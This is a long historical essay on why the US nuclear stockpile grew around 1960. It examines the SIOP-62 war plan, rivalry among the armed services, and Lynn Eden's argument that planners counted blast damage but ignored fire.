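Eisenhower had a chance to set a lower goal in November 1958. Each year the Net Evaluation Subcommittee, a small, secret staff under the National Security Council, estimated what would be left of each side after a hypothetical nuclear war. The National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs of Nuclear War* (2014) describes the 1958 scenario, in which the Soviet Union launched a surprise attack in 1961 and the United States struck back with 805 bombers and 46 missiles. Eisenhower had told the staff to assume an attack on military and industrial targets together, and their plan hit every Soviet city of more than 25,000 people. After a month, 196 million of the Soviet bloc's 952 million people were dead.

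President Eisenhower told the National Security Council that there was a limit to the devastation people could endure. He thought it wrong to go further and require "a 100 per cent pulverization of the Soviet Union". The National Security Archive once described him as evidently appalled by the attack. Its later account, that he thought the destruction about right but opposed any increase, fits his words better. If so, Eisenhower did not favor a minimal attack, since the one he considered sufficient would have killed a fifth of the people in the Soviet bloc.

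He asked for a study of whether targeting military sites alone or an "optimum mix" of military sites and cities would better deter the Soviet Union. General Thomas Hickey and the subcommittee's staff carried it out so secretly that the subcommittee's regular members did not know about it. They also considered a third option, targeting only cities and industry. They finished the study, No. 2009, in October 1959, and it became the basis of the targeting policy for SIOP-62.

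Hickey's staff answered a different question from the president's. In March 1959 the National Security Council had approved a statement of war aims, NSC 5904/1, under which the United States should "prevail" in a general war, survive as a nation, and leave its enemies without the will or ability to fight. Rosenberg argues in the Naval Historical Center essay that the staff therefore focused much more on which targets would allow the United States to win than on which would deter. The optimum mix was the only set of targets that passed the test of winning. Kistiakowsky noted in his diary that prevailing, as the study defined it, meant killing more than a third of the Soviet population and about 100 million Chinese.

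This change of question is good evidence for Rosenberg's view, because it shows a staff delivering something other than what the president asked for without anyone deciding to defy him. But the staff took the word "prevail" from a policy that Eisenhower's council had approved, so the planners were not solely to blame for the change.

The staff's argument for a high damage standard was also weak. They accepted that complete destruction was impractical and too expensive, and called for a 90% chance of reaching the specified damage. They thought a lower standard would raise doubts about whether the target was worth attacking at all. But many targets could be worth attacking for a 70% chance of destruction without being worth the extra weapons needed for 90%.

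In other respects, Study No. 2009 is a poor example of planning that drove growth. The Joint Chiefs of Staff told Kennedy that the study had found the forces already planned for 1963 adequate for the optimum mix. Rosenberg adds that the mix was smaller than the set of targets SAC was already covering. Taken at face value, these findings gave no reason to order more weapons. But the study did give a reason to order more in the future, because it warned that prevailing would become "questionable" once the Soviet Union had long-range missiles, and that the United States would then have to be able to destroy them before launch.

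Eisenhower discussed the study with a few advisers on 12 February 1960. Kistiakowsky privately thought the planned overkill "appalling", and Burke objected to it. Eisenhower showed great concern but still approved the concept. Nobody took minutes, so the only known account is in Kistiakowsky's diary.

The Joint Chiefs' staff then drafted the targeting policy. Their April version ranked nuclear forces first, military and government control centres second, and cities and industry third. The final version, in August, set no priorities. The National Security Archive suggests that the Chiefs thought it best to leave them to the staff in Nebraska who would write the plan. That gave the Nebraska staff a good deal of freedom to decide which targets mattered most, within the high damage standards the Chiefs had set.

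### Four months in Omaha

The planners had from August to early December 1960 to produce a target list and a war plan. They settled their ground rules on 14 September. One rule, in the paper that Blouin and Ingelido circulated, was that planners would apply all available alert forces against the target system. They would use the remaining forces, which needed time to get ready, to make destruction more certain and to reach "lesser priority targets". A planner with weapons to spare could satisfy both these rules and the limit on weapons per target by finding more targets.

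New weapons entered the plan in the same way. According to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, planners assigned a target in advance to any bomber or missile unit due to become ready while the plan was in force. This was convenient because forces changed constantly and planners could not rewrite everything each month. But it also meant that officials could not tell from the plan if the country had more weapons than it needed.

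Sources give different sizes for SIOP-62, mostly because they describe different parts of the plan at different dates. The full force, meaning everything committed to the plan, needed at least 14 hours' preparation.

| Source and date | What it covers | Weapons | Ground zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress report, October 1960 | Alert force, plan unfinished | 1,459 | 654 |
| Message from Omaha, April 1961 | Alert force | 1,706 | 725 |
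| Message from Omaha, April 1961 | Full force | 3,240 | 1,060 |
| Briefing to Kennedy, September 1961 | Alert force | 1,685 | not given |
| Briefing to Kennedy, September 1961 | Full force | 3,267 | 1,060 |

The small differences between the full-force totals probably reflect revisions, which began within weeks of the plan taking effect in April 1961. The alert-force totals rose more between October and April, with 17% more weapons and 11% more ground zeros. Some of that increase may reflect the planners finishing their work, and by April they were also preparing to keep half of SAC's bombers on alert.

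The number of cities targeted depends on what one counts. About 151 of the ground zeros were urban-industrial, but according to a Joint Chiefs' report of June 1961, which Unredacted made public, the full force would attack 295 cities and the alert force 199. Many of these cities presumably had bases or headquarters that the planners had put in another category. The target list included nearly every Soviet city of 50,000 people or more.

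SIOP-62 covered the forces of several commands, not just SAC's, yet it had fewer ground zeros than even the restricted list of 1956 and less than a third as many as the unrestricted one. The target list therefore did not always grow. Part of the difference may come from better grouping of neighbouring installations. The rest suggests that commands listed far more targets when requesting future weapons than they would attack in practice, so inflation is more likely to be found in the requirements studies than in the war plan.

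The plan was large, but the same June report estimated that a pre-emptive American attack would severely damage only 42% of its most important targets, the Soviet Union's strategic attack forces. An officer responsible for protecting American cities could sincerely conclude from that figure that he needed more weapons, while an adviser who looked at the expected deaths concluded that the country had too many.

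### What Kistiakowsky found

Kistiakowsky went to Nebraska in November with George Rathjens of his office and Herbert Scoville, who ran scientific intelligence at the Central Intelligence Agency. He carried a letter from Eisenhower that, by one account, gave him about as much authority as the Secretary of Defense. The National Security Archive says Power and the staff cooperated only because of the letter.

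They found that the staff was following its instructions, but the instructions worried them. Kistiakowsky questioned whether the damage criteria and the planners' procedures led to overkill and had "created unjustified additional 'force requirements'". This is the closest thing to a contemporary statement of Rosenberg's thesis, and it came from someone who had seen the plan and did not represent any of the armed services. However, he raised it as a doubt that deserved investigation, and he did not trace any particular weapons order to the plan.

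He also complained that the planners used the same target list whether the United States struck first or second, and that even in a retaliatory attack they assigned five weapons to some Soviet military targets, which might by then be empty airfields. He thought a pre-emptive strike by the alert force would be so destructive that the rest of the force might not be needed.

The estimates of deaths give his last point some support. Kaplan's research in the Burke papers put them at 175 million for the alert force and 285 million for the full force. The alert force alone would have come close to the 196 million deaths of the imaginary war in 1958, which Eisenhower had thought about right, and the full force would have exceeded that total by almost half. But the Joint Chiefs' June 1961 figures for the full force were lower, with about 108 million deaths in the Soviet Union, 104 million in China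 and 2.6 million in Poland, or only about a tenth more than the 1958 total. The estimates came from different staffs, and the planners in Nebraska probably underestimated casualties because they focused on blast, so it's uncertain how far SIOP-62 went beyond what the president had accepted two years earlier.

Eisenhower's alarm at Kistiakowsky's report is also less well documented than its fame suggests. He told his naval aide that the report had frightened him, and the aide repeated the remark to Burke over the telephone. Rosenberg saw the record of that call in 1981, but it was missing when the papers briefly became available again in 1997.

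Eisenhower let the plan go ahead for several reasons. Kistiakowsky himself had advised it. The alternative, at least for the coming year, was to go back to separate plans. In March 1960 SAC had been responsible for about half of the scheduled targets and other commands for the rest. There was considerable overlap, and efforts to coordinate them had not worked well. The president had told Burke in August that he wanted the first strike to be simultaneous and "completely integrated", and SIOP-62 achieved that. He also had less than two months left in office, too little time to write new guidance and a new plan.

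Rosenberg's Naval Historical Center essay adds reasons that had little to do with timing. Eisenhower believed that the more terrible a nuclear war looked, the less likely the Soviet Union was to start one, so he may have disliked the plan and still found it useful. He also knew that Democrats in Congress, who were already accusing him of letting the Soviet Union get ahead in bombers and missiles, would attack any limit he announced.

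Secretary of Defense Thomas Gates and the Joint Chiefs had reviewed the finished plan in Omaha on 1 December and approved it the next day. Eisenhower sent Kistiakowsky's report to Gates. On 20 January 1961, his last day in the job, Gates passed it to the Chiefs and the planners for comment. In February, Power told the Chiefs that the existing guidance was adequate for the next plan. In March, the Air Force's chief of staff responded to the report by disputing a statistical comparison between SIOP-62 and Study No. 2009, but he avoided the main criticisms.

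### What the argument still has to show

The most obvious problem with the idea that the SIOP drove the growth is that the United States already had 18,638 nuclear weapons at the end of 1960, and SIOP-62 did not take effect until the following April. For the 1950s, Rosenberg's case has to rest on the earlier requirements studies. A historian would need to show that the Joint Chiefs passed the numbers in those studies on to the Atomic Energy Commission, and that the commission built more weapons as a result. The available record of 1956 leaves that link in doubt, partly because the government has removed the numbers of weapons from SAC's study and still withholds those of the other commands.

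The SIOP could have driven growth after 1960. The Joint Chiefs' 1961 requirements, which would have doubled the stockpile, are consistent with that, but McNamara refused to meet them in full. If the planning process kept generating demands that a determined civilian could refuse, it explains the pressure for weapons better than it explains the number built.

The argument also depends on there being targets that owed more to planning procedure than to Soviet activity. If Soviet engineers were building airfields and missile sites as fast as SAC added them to its lists, the planners were mostly recording Soviet construction. Someone with access to the later lists could test this by checking how many of the sites behind the 1,055 projected ground zeros of 1956 had appeared by 1959, and whether SAC gave up its claim to weapons for those that had not. In his 1994 essay, Rosenberg himself named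 Soviet nuclear weapons and the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe as the two greatest external causes of the growth. That is compatible with his earlier thesis if the planning process added to the growth those causes would have produced anyway.

There is fairly good evidence that the planning process added to the growth. The planners exceeded the Joint Chiefs' minimum for assurance of delivery by more than rounding can explain, although both faced the same enemy and served the same president. That excess might explain a plan 50% larger than it needed to be, but not a stockpile that had grown more than sixtyfold in ten years.

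SAC's target list also did not account for most of the stockpile. To explain the whole arsenal, Rosenberg's view would have to apply to the other commands too. Each would have to have drawn up its own list, chosen its own margins and submitted a total that nobody had the authority or the information to cut.

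## The view that rivalry between the services drove the growth

On this view, target lists grew because the commands that drew them up were also competing for money and missions. A service with many targets to cover could ask for more bombers, missiles or submarines, while one with few might lose both funds and missions to its rivals, so no service gained by shortening its own list.

Admiral Roy Johnson, a Navy officer, was deputy director of the JSTPS from 1961 to 1963. Burr quotes him as saying in 1980 that SAC's people never seemed satisfied "that to kill once was enough", because overkill had built up SAC's prestige and "created the need for more forces, for a larger budget". Johnson had watched the planners at work, but he was describing a rival service's motives nearly twenty years later. He was probably also the Rear Admiral Roy Johnson who argued in 1957 for basing deterrence on the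 Navy's submarines, although the documents give different middle initials.

Johnson gives no cases in which SAC added targets because money was at stake, and a historian would need such cases to prove his charge. But the link between targets and money also has support from the Air Force's side. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, which the Air Force Association publishes, McNamara later turned against counterforce partly because the services, "especially the Air Force", could use the doctrine to justify budget increases.

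### What each service stood to lose

In 1959 the Air Force received nearly half of the defence budget, but its share never exceeded 39% between 1965 and 2008, the year Glenn Kent published his memoir, *Thinking About America's Defense*. Kent was the Air Force colonel who managed his service's side of the fight over the war plan.

The Navy wanted more of that money. Gerry Miller, one of its planners, recalled in *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age; Interview with Gerry Miller* (American Archive of Public Broadcasting, 1986) that "all the dollars" were going to nuclear warfare, so the Navy scrambled to get a role in it. He thought much of what its aircraft carriers could do with nuclear weapons before about 1959 was marginal. By his account, the Navy pursued nuclear weapons partly to protect its funding. Johnson said something similar about SAC.

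The Polaris submarine gave the Navy a much stronger claim, because an enemy would struggle to find it. In 1958 the Secretary of Defense let the services comment on one another's programmes, and both the Army and the Air Force questioned Polaris's accuracy. Admiral Burke told his admirals that the Air Force was trying to kill Polaris by making "drastic claims" about how cheaply and quickly it could build its own new missile, Minuteman, as Burr recounts in *How Much is Enough?* (2009).

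Rivalry could also raise the number of weapons without anyone exaggerating a threat. If two commands aimed at the same airfield, neither had much reason to give it up. The commands held worldwide conferences to compare their plans, but Miller said that "nothing was really done about it." Thomas Gates, the Secretary of Defense, told Eisenhower in July 1960 that the commands were coordinating "without benefit of referee" and that the arrangement used a lot of nuclear raw materials. According to the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, he added that the Navy did not plan to deliver some of its weapons until about fifteen days into a war. Eisenhower replied that the original mistake had been not creating a single service in 1947.

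### Who would write the plan

In August 1959 General Nathan Twining, the Air Force officer who chaired the Joint Chiefs, proposed a single war plan and said SAC's commander should write it. The Air Force also wanted a unified strategic command that would control Polaris. Miller remembered General Power saying that he did not mind who led it, but that an Air Force officer was the logical choice because SAC would deliver about 90% of the explosive power.

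Kent's superior told him that the Air Force must not lose. Kent advised dropping the bid for control of the submarines, which was bound to provoke the Navy, and asking instead for a joint planning staff at SAC's headquarters with a Navy admiral as deputy. Power agreed reluctantly. In 1986, Miller's interviewer said Kent insisted he had never heard anyone say they wanted to command Polaris. But Kent's memoir traces the dispute to an Air Force recommendation that SAC take control of the submarines, so the Navy had good reason to be suspicious.

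SAC's computers were central to the Air Force's case. The Air Force insisted that whoever drew up the target list must have "electronic computing machines of considerable capacity" immediately available, which favoured SAC. This apparently persuaded Gates. The Navy's finding that computers did less than 5% of the targeting work badly weakened the argument, but it came in late October, more than two months after Eisenhower had backed the new arrangement. SAC also had experienced planners. Miller, who distrusted SAC's motives, still called its targeting "far better than the other services".

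Burke took his case to Eisenhower on 11 August 1960. According to his own notes, published by the State Department's Office of the Historian as *Draft Memorandum for the Record*, he warned that SAC's target list would be completely different from one written by the Joint Chiefs' staff. Eisenhower thought it hardly mattered who wrote the plan, since the Chiefs could check it. Burke answered that if the Chiefs' organization could not make the plan, it would have great difficulty checking it, especially in a hurry. Twining said the Navy would wreck the plan unless the president made an irrevocable decision at once. After two hours, Eisenhower chose a trial, with a final decision to follow.

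Four days later, Burke warned Gates that unless the target list and the plan were closely analysed, they could radically change weapons requirements, force levels and "the whole budget procedure". Gates expected the opposite. In the State Department Office of the Historian's *Memorandum for the Record*, he says the new staff would let the Joint Chiefs "get hold of SAC" and would save the Navy from losing its submarines in a more radical reorganization later. He also expected a small target list, but SIOP-62 had 1,060 ground zeros, which fitted Burke's expectation of a big one.

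### The Navy's smaller force

The Navy had been working on an alternative since at least January 1957. Vice Admiral Ruthven Libby, its head of plans, argued that SAC and the Soviet Union were each preparing to destroy every airfield and atomic installation the other had, so weapons based in the United States gave the Soviet Union a military reason to attack the country. Putting the missiles on submarines, he argued, would remove that reason. Libby denied "casting envious eyes" on SAC, but he wrote that submarines could replace much of what it did.

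Johnson's 1957 paper also argued that ten weapons reaching their targets would cause a quarter as many casualties as a hundred would. The other ninety would add only three times as many casualties as the first ten, so deterrence depended on being sure that a few weapons would arrive. Paul Backus, a Navy commander, named this idea "finite deterrence" in 1959. That year the Navy argued that the power to destroy 100 to 200 Soviet cities was enough, and that 45 Polaris submarines would be nearly the whole force required.

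An early 1960 version of the Navy's plan listed 232 targets. Forty-five submarines with 16 missiles each would have carried 720 missiles, or about three for each target. SIOP-62 also used about three weapons for each ground zero. The Navy kept this generous margin partly because some submarines would always be in port or in transit. Its plan was smaller almost entirely because its target list was shorter. The list was also less likely to grow, because a new Soviet missile site gave SAC another target but didn't add a city to the Navy's list.

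Eisenhower's budget director, Maurice Stans, asked defence officials why the country needed other long-range missiles, SAC's aircraft and overseas bases if Polaris could destroy enough targets to destroy Russia. They told him that was "someone else's problem".

### The Air Force's reply

Lieutenant General David Burchinal, an Air Force planner, told the Air War College in January 1961 that finite deterrence was only "part of a strategy". He thought Soviet leaders most feared losing their military power, above all their nuclear forces. If the United States could threaten only cities, Soviet leaders might feel free to attack its allies. A president who destroyed Soviet cities in response to an invasion of Western Europe could expect to lose American cities, so Soviet leaders might well doubt that he would do it. Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger said in 1974 that the credibility of such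 a threat would be "close to zero" in most circumstances.

The Air Force also claimed the moral advantage. Twining had said in 1954 that it made a great difference whether a country won by disarming its enemy or by depopulating it. Burke replied that attacks on military bases would kill many more people than attacks on cities, because attacks on bases relied on large weapons exploding at ground level. In 1959 the Air Force's chief of staff wanted old Navy statements condemning the bombing of cities to use against Burke. His assistant had found none and suggested searching the Navy's papers from a 1949 dispute over an Air Force bomber.

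Twining argued for a large force because he thought prevailing in a general war was so important that planners should err on the safe side. Russell Dougherty, a former SAC commander, defended large numbers with an analogy in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How the Ducks Line Up*. A shotgun shell holds about 300 pellets, he said, but nobody can kill 300 ducks with it, because that is "not the way the ducks line up". The analogy is fair if a planner expects many weapons to fail, but SAC's planners, unlike a hunter firing pellets, chose where every weapon would go and often aimed several at the same point.

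Burke thought extra weapons could be dangerous as well as expensive, because a force that had to strike quickly or lose its bases might start "a war which would not otherwise occur". If he was right, the case for erring on the safe side was weaker, because planners who enlarged such a force increased one risk to reduce another.

McNamara belonged to no service, and in September 1961 he sided with the Air Force against a minimum deterrent. He told Kennedy that it could neither hit the Soviet forces held back for later attacks nor deter aggression against allies. Yet he backed 41 Polaris submarines, almost exactly what Burke had wanted. He also eventually backed 1,000 Minuteman missiles, a compromise with the Air Force, which had asked for many more. Burke had proposed his submarines as the main deterrent, but they were added to SAC's bombers and missiles instead. This is probably the best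 evidence that rivalry enlarged the arsenal, since a government that found it hard to choose between two services could fund them both.

### The objections to SIOP-62

The services also fought over the assumptions in the first joint plan. According to Kent, the Air Force wanted to allow for bad weather that might ground the Navy's carrier aircraft. The Army and Navy said SAC was overestimating how many bombers would survive and get through, and how hard Soviet factories were to destroy. Both criticisms made SAC's case look weaker, but only the second supported a smaller arsenal, since overestimating how hard the factories were to destroy would raise requirements. If fewer bombers would get through, planners would need more weapons.

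Before the Chiefs met in Omaha to approve the plan, Kent found a way round the quarrel by proposing to present the plan purely as the best use of existing forces, "with not a hint as to any requirement". Power then asked the Army and Navy only whether they wanted to change which weapon was assigned to which ground zero. He accepted all their changes, five of them from the Navy, and told Gates that nobody now disputed the plan. Gates ruled that it should be approved that day. When Burke pointed out that the Chiefs had never formally received it, Gates gave them one night. Kent misremembers the date of the meeting as 18 December, but Burke had already described it on 4 December in *Memorandum From Burke to Flag and General Officers*.

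General George Decker, the Army's chief of staff, wrote in January 1961 that SIOP-62 simply reflected what "the forces made available" could do. Kent had used this feature to win approval, but Decker objected to it and wanted the planners to start from more precise objectives.

Other commanders criticized the plan's scale. Burke thought even its minimum target list, then about 750 ground zeros, was too large, and asked for a study of worldwide contamination. Burke and Felt complained that the damage criteria counted only blast. Felt, whose forces in the Pacific might lie downwind, warned that American weapons could be "a hazard to ourselves as well as our enemy". Vice Admiral Fitzhugh Lee, the acting commander in the Atlantic, said the full force would do more damage than the plan's objectives required, and wanted the option of sparing some types of targets.

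General David Shoup, the commandant of the Marine Corps, raised the simplest objection. In Kaplan's account, which the National Security Archive retells, Shoup saw a chart showing tens of millions of Chinese deaths and asked Power what would happen if China was not fighting. Power said he hoped nobody would think of that, because it would "really screw up the plan". Shoup answered that it was not a good plan if it killed millions of Chinese "when it isn't even their war". In February he put his objection in writing. Eisenhower's policy allowed attacks on China "as necessary", but the plan treated targets in the Soviet Union, China and their allies as a single list. The planning staff maintained that the attack was designed to be carried out as a whole.

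### Self-interested critics

The Navy's criticism was partly self-interested. Burke was pressing for more submarines while asking how much was enough. Lee wanted to aim Polaris at cities, the targets its missiles were accurate enough to hit. Early in 1961, senior admirals warned that a colleague's proposal for a sea-based deterrent would look "parochial" because it would let the Navy do the job alone. Another admiral, Thomas Moorer, thought the Air Force was too entrenched to permit such a shift in funding and recommended getting along with the other services. The Army's restraint also had limits, since its leaders had recently contemplated 151,000 nuclear weapons.

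But people who had no submarine program to promote reached similar conclusions. In January 1959, Gerard Smith, who ran policy planning at the State Department, proposed a "finite" target list and a smaller, less vulnerable force. Shoup's service had the smallest nuclear role of the four and little to gain from his question about China. Anyone with access to the plan could also check some of the Navy's claims, such as the 97% assurance of delivery for 202 ground zeros.

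The Navy owed much of that access to the merger it had opposed. SAC expected five or six naval officers in Omaha, but Burke sent about forty. The officers could now see how SAC planned, but they worked for Power. When Burke accused Miller of not doing his job properly, Miller replied that his orders were to report to Power. Burke had predicted something like this when he compared the Navy's representatives to a bug encased in plastic.

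Separate planning had not been much of a check either, because the Navy had no power to shorten SAC's list and the commands duplicated one another's targets. The merger did remove the chance of a competing plan. Gates could hear objections to SIOP-62, but he had no complete alternative to compare it with and had to decide within days.

Rivalry did get the critics' case to the president, because the Navy had prompted Kistiakowsky's visit to Omaha. George Rathjens, who went with him, later told WGBH, a Boston broadcaster, that Eisenhower was "visibly upset" by their report and expressed reservations about Power. Rathjens expected SAC to have a new commander within a week, but Power kept the job until 1964.

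## The view that experts counted only what they could measure

The planners in Nebraska counted only blast damage when they calculated what SIOP-62 would destroy, and ignored damage from fire. Burke and Felt objected, but the rule stayed in place for more than thirty years after the quarrel between the services ended. In *Whole World on Fire* (2004), Lynn Eden, a sociologist at Stanford University, argues that this happened because skilled people worked on the problem they knew how to solve, became very good at it, and came to regard fire as unpredictable. She rejects ambition and a cover-up as explanations. In *City on Fire*, an article drawn from the book, Eden (2004) writes that counting blast alone allowed planners to demand a far larger arsenal than necessary.

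### How much fire could add

Eden's main example is a 300-kiloton weapon, about twenty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, exploding 1,500 feet above the Pentagon on a clear day. The blast would crush the Pentagon and knock down nearby buildings. The heat would start fires over a much larger area, and within tens of minutes they would merge into one mass fire, or firestorm, covering 40 to 65 square miles. Burr (2004), in *It Is Certain There Will be Many Firestorms*, quotes her conclusion that the fire would "extinguish all life" there.

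Estimates of how much fire adds to blast damage vary widely. Eden calls a doubling "very conservative". Karl Weick (2005), in a review of *Whole World on Fire*, puts the effects of fire at two to five times those of blast. But Burr reports that a 1990 study for the Defense Nuclear Agency, the Pentagon's office for weapons effects, applied that range to the damage radius. Area grows with the square of the radius, so fire would destroy 4 to 25 times as much area as blast.

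The gap between fire and blast also depends on the size of the bomb. The physicist Theodore Postol explains why in *Possible Fatalities from Superfires Following Nuclear Attacks in or Near Urban Areas* (1986). Blast energy fills a volume, so the distance at which it produces a given pressure grows with the cube root of the bomb's power. Heat spreads over the surface of a sphere, so its range grows with the square root. A bomb ten times as powerful therefore flattens about 4.6 times as much area but can set fire to up to ten times as much, depending on how much heat the air absorbs. Leaving out fire became a bigger mistake when hydrogen bombs replaced the first atomic bombs.

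### How blast became the measure

Eden bases her explanation on what she calls an organizational frame, an organization's settled way of deciding what counts as a problem or a solution. A frame affects whom the organization hires and what research it funds. The people it hires learn more about the problem they were given, and then tend to see new problems in the same terms.

In Eden's account, the blast frame began with the American doctrine of precision bombing, which aimed at individual factories. Weick lists several sources for the doctrine, including opposition to bombing civilians, the Army's tradition of marksmanship, and early practice in coastal defence, where a bomb had to hit a ship. During the Second World War, intelligence analysts learned to predict how explosives would damage particular structures. The Air Force also had plenty of experience with fire from burning Japanese cities,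 but its analysts did not develop a comparable method for predicting fire damage.

The analysts who surveyed Hiroshima and Nagasaki were looking mainly for blast damage. Some complained that fire had made it harder to assess, according to *Book Review on Fire*, a 2005 letter to *Physics Today* by Harold Brode, a physicist who had spent decades studying nuclear blast. By the early 1950s, Air Force intelligence had developed vulnerability numbers, which described how well different structures would withstand blast. Planners could use them to work out the probability of damage, one of the two factors in damage expectancy. They had no equivalent numbers for fire, so even a planner who expected a firestorm had no accepted way to include it in the calculation.

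Weapons tests then gave the analysts more data on blast. In March 1953, engineers in Nevada exposed a wooden house to a nuclear explosion after making it highly fire-resistant. According to Postol, the precautions for such houses included white paint to reflect the flash, metal blinds, asbestos cement shingles, and no gas or electricity. These precautions made sense for studying blast, since a fire would have destroyed some of the evidence of what the shock wave did, but they also produced a record in which nuclear explosions knocked houses down without burning them.

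John Lewis, who planned several of the Pentagon's nuclear tests, describes the effect on his colleagues in another letter in Physics Today's *Book Review on Fire* (2005). Researchers kept experiments on heat separate from those on structures. As results from the test sites replaced the Japanese data, fire damage "faded in importance". Lewis thought the researchers had fallen into a kind of group-think.

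Analysts considered fire too unpredictable to study, so research money went elsewhere and fire remained unpredictable. Weick calls this a self-fulfilling prophecy. AI benchmarks may create a similar problem if researchers put most of their effort into what the benchmarks measure.

The planners knew about the danger of fire. In 1952, analysts at RAND, the Air Force's research organization, warned that a five-megaton bomb on a city would cause a firestorm up to four miles away. In November 1960, Gates had an aide tell General Power that counting only blast had "perhaps" raised weapons requirements unrealistically. The planning staff considered fire in a June 1961 study of damage criteria, but concluded that firestorms "may or may not occur".

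Uncertainty alone is a poor reason for giving fire no weight. The same planners guessed how much unknown defences would lower a bomber's chance of success, so they could have made a low estimate for fire too. But allowing for defences and leaving out fire both made the attack look less effective, so general caution might explain the two choices as well as a blast frame does.

### From missing fire to extra weapons

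An example with invented numbers shows how leaving out fire can raise a requirement. Suppose factories are spread evenly over 120 square miles and a planner must destroy half of them. If the planner's tables list 10 square miles destroyed per weapon, six weapons must arrive. If each has a 50% chance of arriving, the planner assigns 12. If each weapon actually destroys 20 square miles when fire is included, three arrivals would be enough and the planner could assign six.

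| | Blast only | Blast and fire |
|---|---|---|
| Area destroyed by each weapon that arrives | 10 square miles | 20 square miles |
| Arrivals needed to destroy 60 square miles | 6 | 3 |
| Weapons assigned if half arrive | 12 | 6 |

The planner who assigned 12 weapons would also underestimate the damage. If six weapons arrived and their fires did not overlap, they would destroy all 120 square miles, twice as much as the plan predicted.

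The saving would be much smaller for a single factory that blast was already likely to destroy. Suppose each weapon has a 50% chance of arriving and, if it does, a 95% chance of destroying the factory by blast. By the formula, a 90% chance of destroying the factory takes 3.6 weapons. If fire made destruction certain whenever a weapon arrived, it would still take 3.3. Fire might save more weapons by letting one aiming point cover neighbouring factories that would otherwise need two. Fire would make little difference to a buried missile silo.

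About 151 of SIOP-62's 1,060 ground zeros were urban-industrial. If each of these had the average of three weapons, and counting fire damage had halved that number, the plan would have needed about 230 fewer weapons, or 7% of the total. Halving the weapons for every target would have cut more than 1,600. The true figure is probably in between, because many military bases had buildings and fuel that would burn, but fire would have done little damage to some targets.

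Leaving out fire could also mislead a president about how many people an attack would kill. Postol estimated that explosions of around a megaton in or near cities might kill two to four times as many people as predicted by the standard method, which used the death rate from Hiroshima for each level of blast pressure. He also thought a limited attack on industry might kill two to three times as many people as the government predicted for an attack aimed at the population.

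### The attempt to add fire

By the late 1970s, Brode was trying to find a way to predict fire damage. Earlier researchers had thought that a mass fire depended heavily on the weather and other local conditions. Brode argued that such a fire largely creates its own conditions, because the rising hot air draws in strong winds. In 1983 he and Richard Small told the Defense Nuclear Agency that fire damage could be predicted as reliably as blast damage.

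Brode also made his method easy for planners to adopt by expressing fire damage in vulnerability numbers, so they could add it to their existing calculations. Weick thinks this is why Brode's work got further than earlier attempts. Even so, the planners kept asking for more research, and in 1988 someone wrote to Brode that fire predictions were still a long way off.

In the early 1990s, Vice Admiral Michael Colley, the deputy director of the JSTPS, cancelled the research. He doubted that anyone could predict fire, and he saw no need to try because fire would only make a devastating attack worse. "Fire is gravy," he told Eden. Weick adds that budget cuts, staff turnover and the changing Soviet threat had also slowed the work.

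Colley's answer was reasonable if the only question was whether the attack would be destructive enough. By 1991 SAC assumed that almost any weapon that arrived would destroy its target, so counting fire damage would hardly have changed the number of warheads for each aiming point. But it might have reduced the number of aiming points, and Colley's answer did not address whether a smaller attack would have been enough.

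Research on fire later resumed. The Nautilus Institute's *Lynn Eden/Hal Brode Nuclear Correspondence*, a catalogue of their papers, lists a guide to nuclear fire that Brode wrote for the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency in 2000. He also presented his work at a workshop in 2004. But in *Response to My Critics* (2006), Eden wrote that advocates of including fire in war plans had still not succeeded.

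### Could planners have predicted fire?

In a review of *Whole World on Fire* for *Physics Today*, the physicist Peter Zimmerman (2005) argued that planners in 1960 had no reliable way to calculate mass fires, because none existed until the 1980s. He saw badly paid people working under pressure in an organization slow to change, not a plot to hide the effects of fire.

Zimmerman also thought Eden had exaggerated the importance of fire by setting the explosion in her example too close to the ground. When a bomb explodes higher up, the shock wave reflects off the ground and reinforces itself, which spreads the blast damage further. But Zimmerman wrongly described her example as a 100-kiloton explosion at ground level. Eden (2005) corrected him in *Book Review on Fire*. Zimmerman (2005) apologized for the mistake in his reply but maintained that a fair comparison with Hiroshima required a height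 of about 5,000 feet. In her final response, Eden (2005) said her own figures strengthened her case.

Brode defended 1,500 feet as a reasonable height for an explosion meant to destroy the Pentagon, which has important offices underground. He conceded that a higher explosion might damage city buildings over a larger area. Zimmerman's objection therefore weakens the Pentagon example as a general comparison of blast and fire. The objection has less force against Postol's estimates, which assumed explosions at 6,500 to 8,000 feet.

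The lack of a fire model before the 1980s fits both explanations. Zimmerman takes it as a reason for leaving fire out, while Eden sees it as the result of decades of spending on blast. Brode said planners could have included fire in 1948, 1954 or 1958. If he was right, they chose not to. But Brode had a personal stake in the method, and even Postol, whose work Eden relied on, called his own estimate of how far fires might spread "highly speculative". A planner who had to be 90% sure of destroying a target could reasonably refuse to depend on that estimate, but he would still have had little reason to assume that fire would do no damage.

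Zimmerman also accused Eden of inventing a conspiracy. She replied that she had argued against explaining the omission by organizational interests, and Brode and Lewis, who had both worked on weapons effects, agreed that there had been no conspiracy. One letter in Burr's collection suggests that interests may have played some part. In February 1957 Captain John Morse, an aide to the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, described a Pentagon study that questioned the habit of ignoring "bonus" effects and concluded that less powerful weapons could do the required damage. Morse wrote that the Pentagon had "rigorously suppressed" the study and destroyed every copy. He mentioned fallout and not fire, but the suppression he described is hard to explain by habit alone.

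In *Comments on Lynn Eden's Whole World on Fire*, Thomas Hughes (2006) suggested that planners might have found fire too horrible to think about, or feared that the public would. Eden had considered both possibilities and found little sign of either. She also acknowledged a more serious risk to her argument, that further evidence might prove Postol and Brode wrong about the physics, which she had treated as settled because she found them convincing. If it did, her account could still explain why the Air Force studied blast so much more than fire, but her claim that the arsenal was far too large would lose much of its support.

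### Why the error does not explain the growth

Suppose the blast-only rule made requirements twice as high as they should have been in both 1950 and 1960. The rule would not explain why the 1960 total was larger than the 1950 total. To explain that, it would have to overstate requirements by a larger factor in 1960.

The error from counting blast damage but not fire damage probably grew in the 1950s, when the average power of an American nuclear weapon rose from about 33 kilotons to 1.1 megatons. By Postol's scaling rules, the area exposed to fire could have increased about three times as much as the area exposed to a given level of blast. But the stockpile grew more than sixtyfold between 1950 and 1960, and even this larger error could account for only a small part of that growth.

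The explanation works less well after 1960. By 1991 the average weapon's yield had fallen to about 200 kilotons, which would have made the error smaller. Yet American missiles and bombers could carry far more weapons by then than SIOP-62 had called for.

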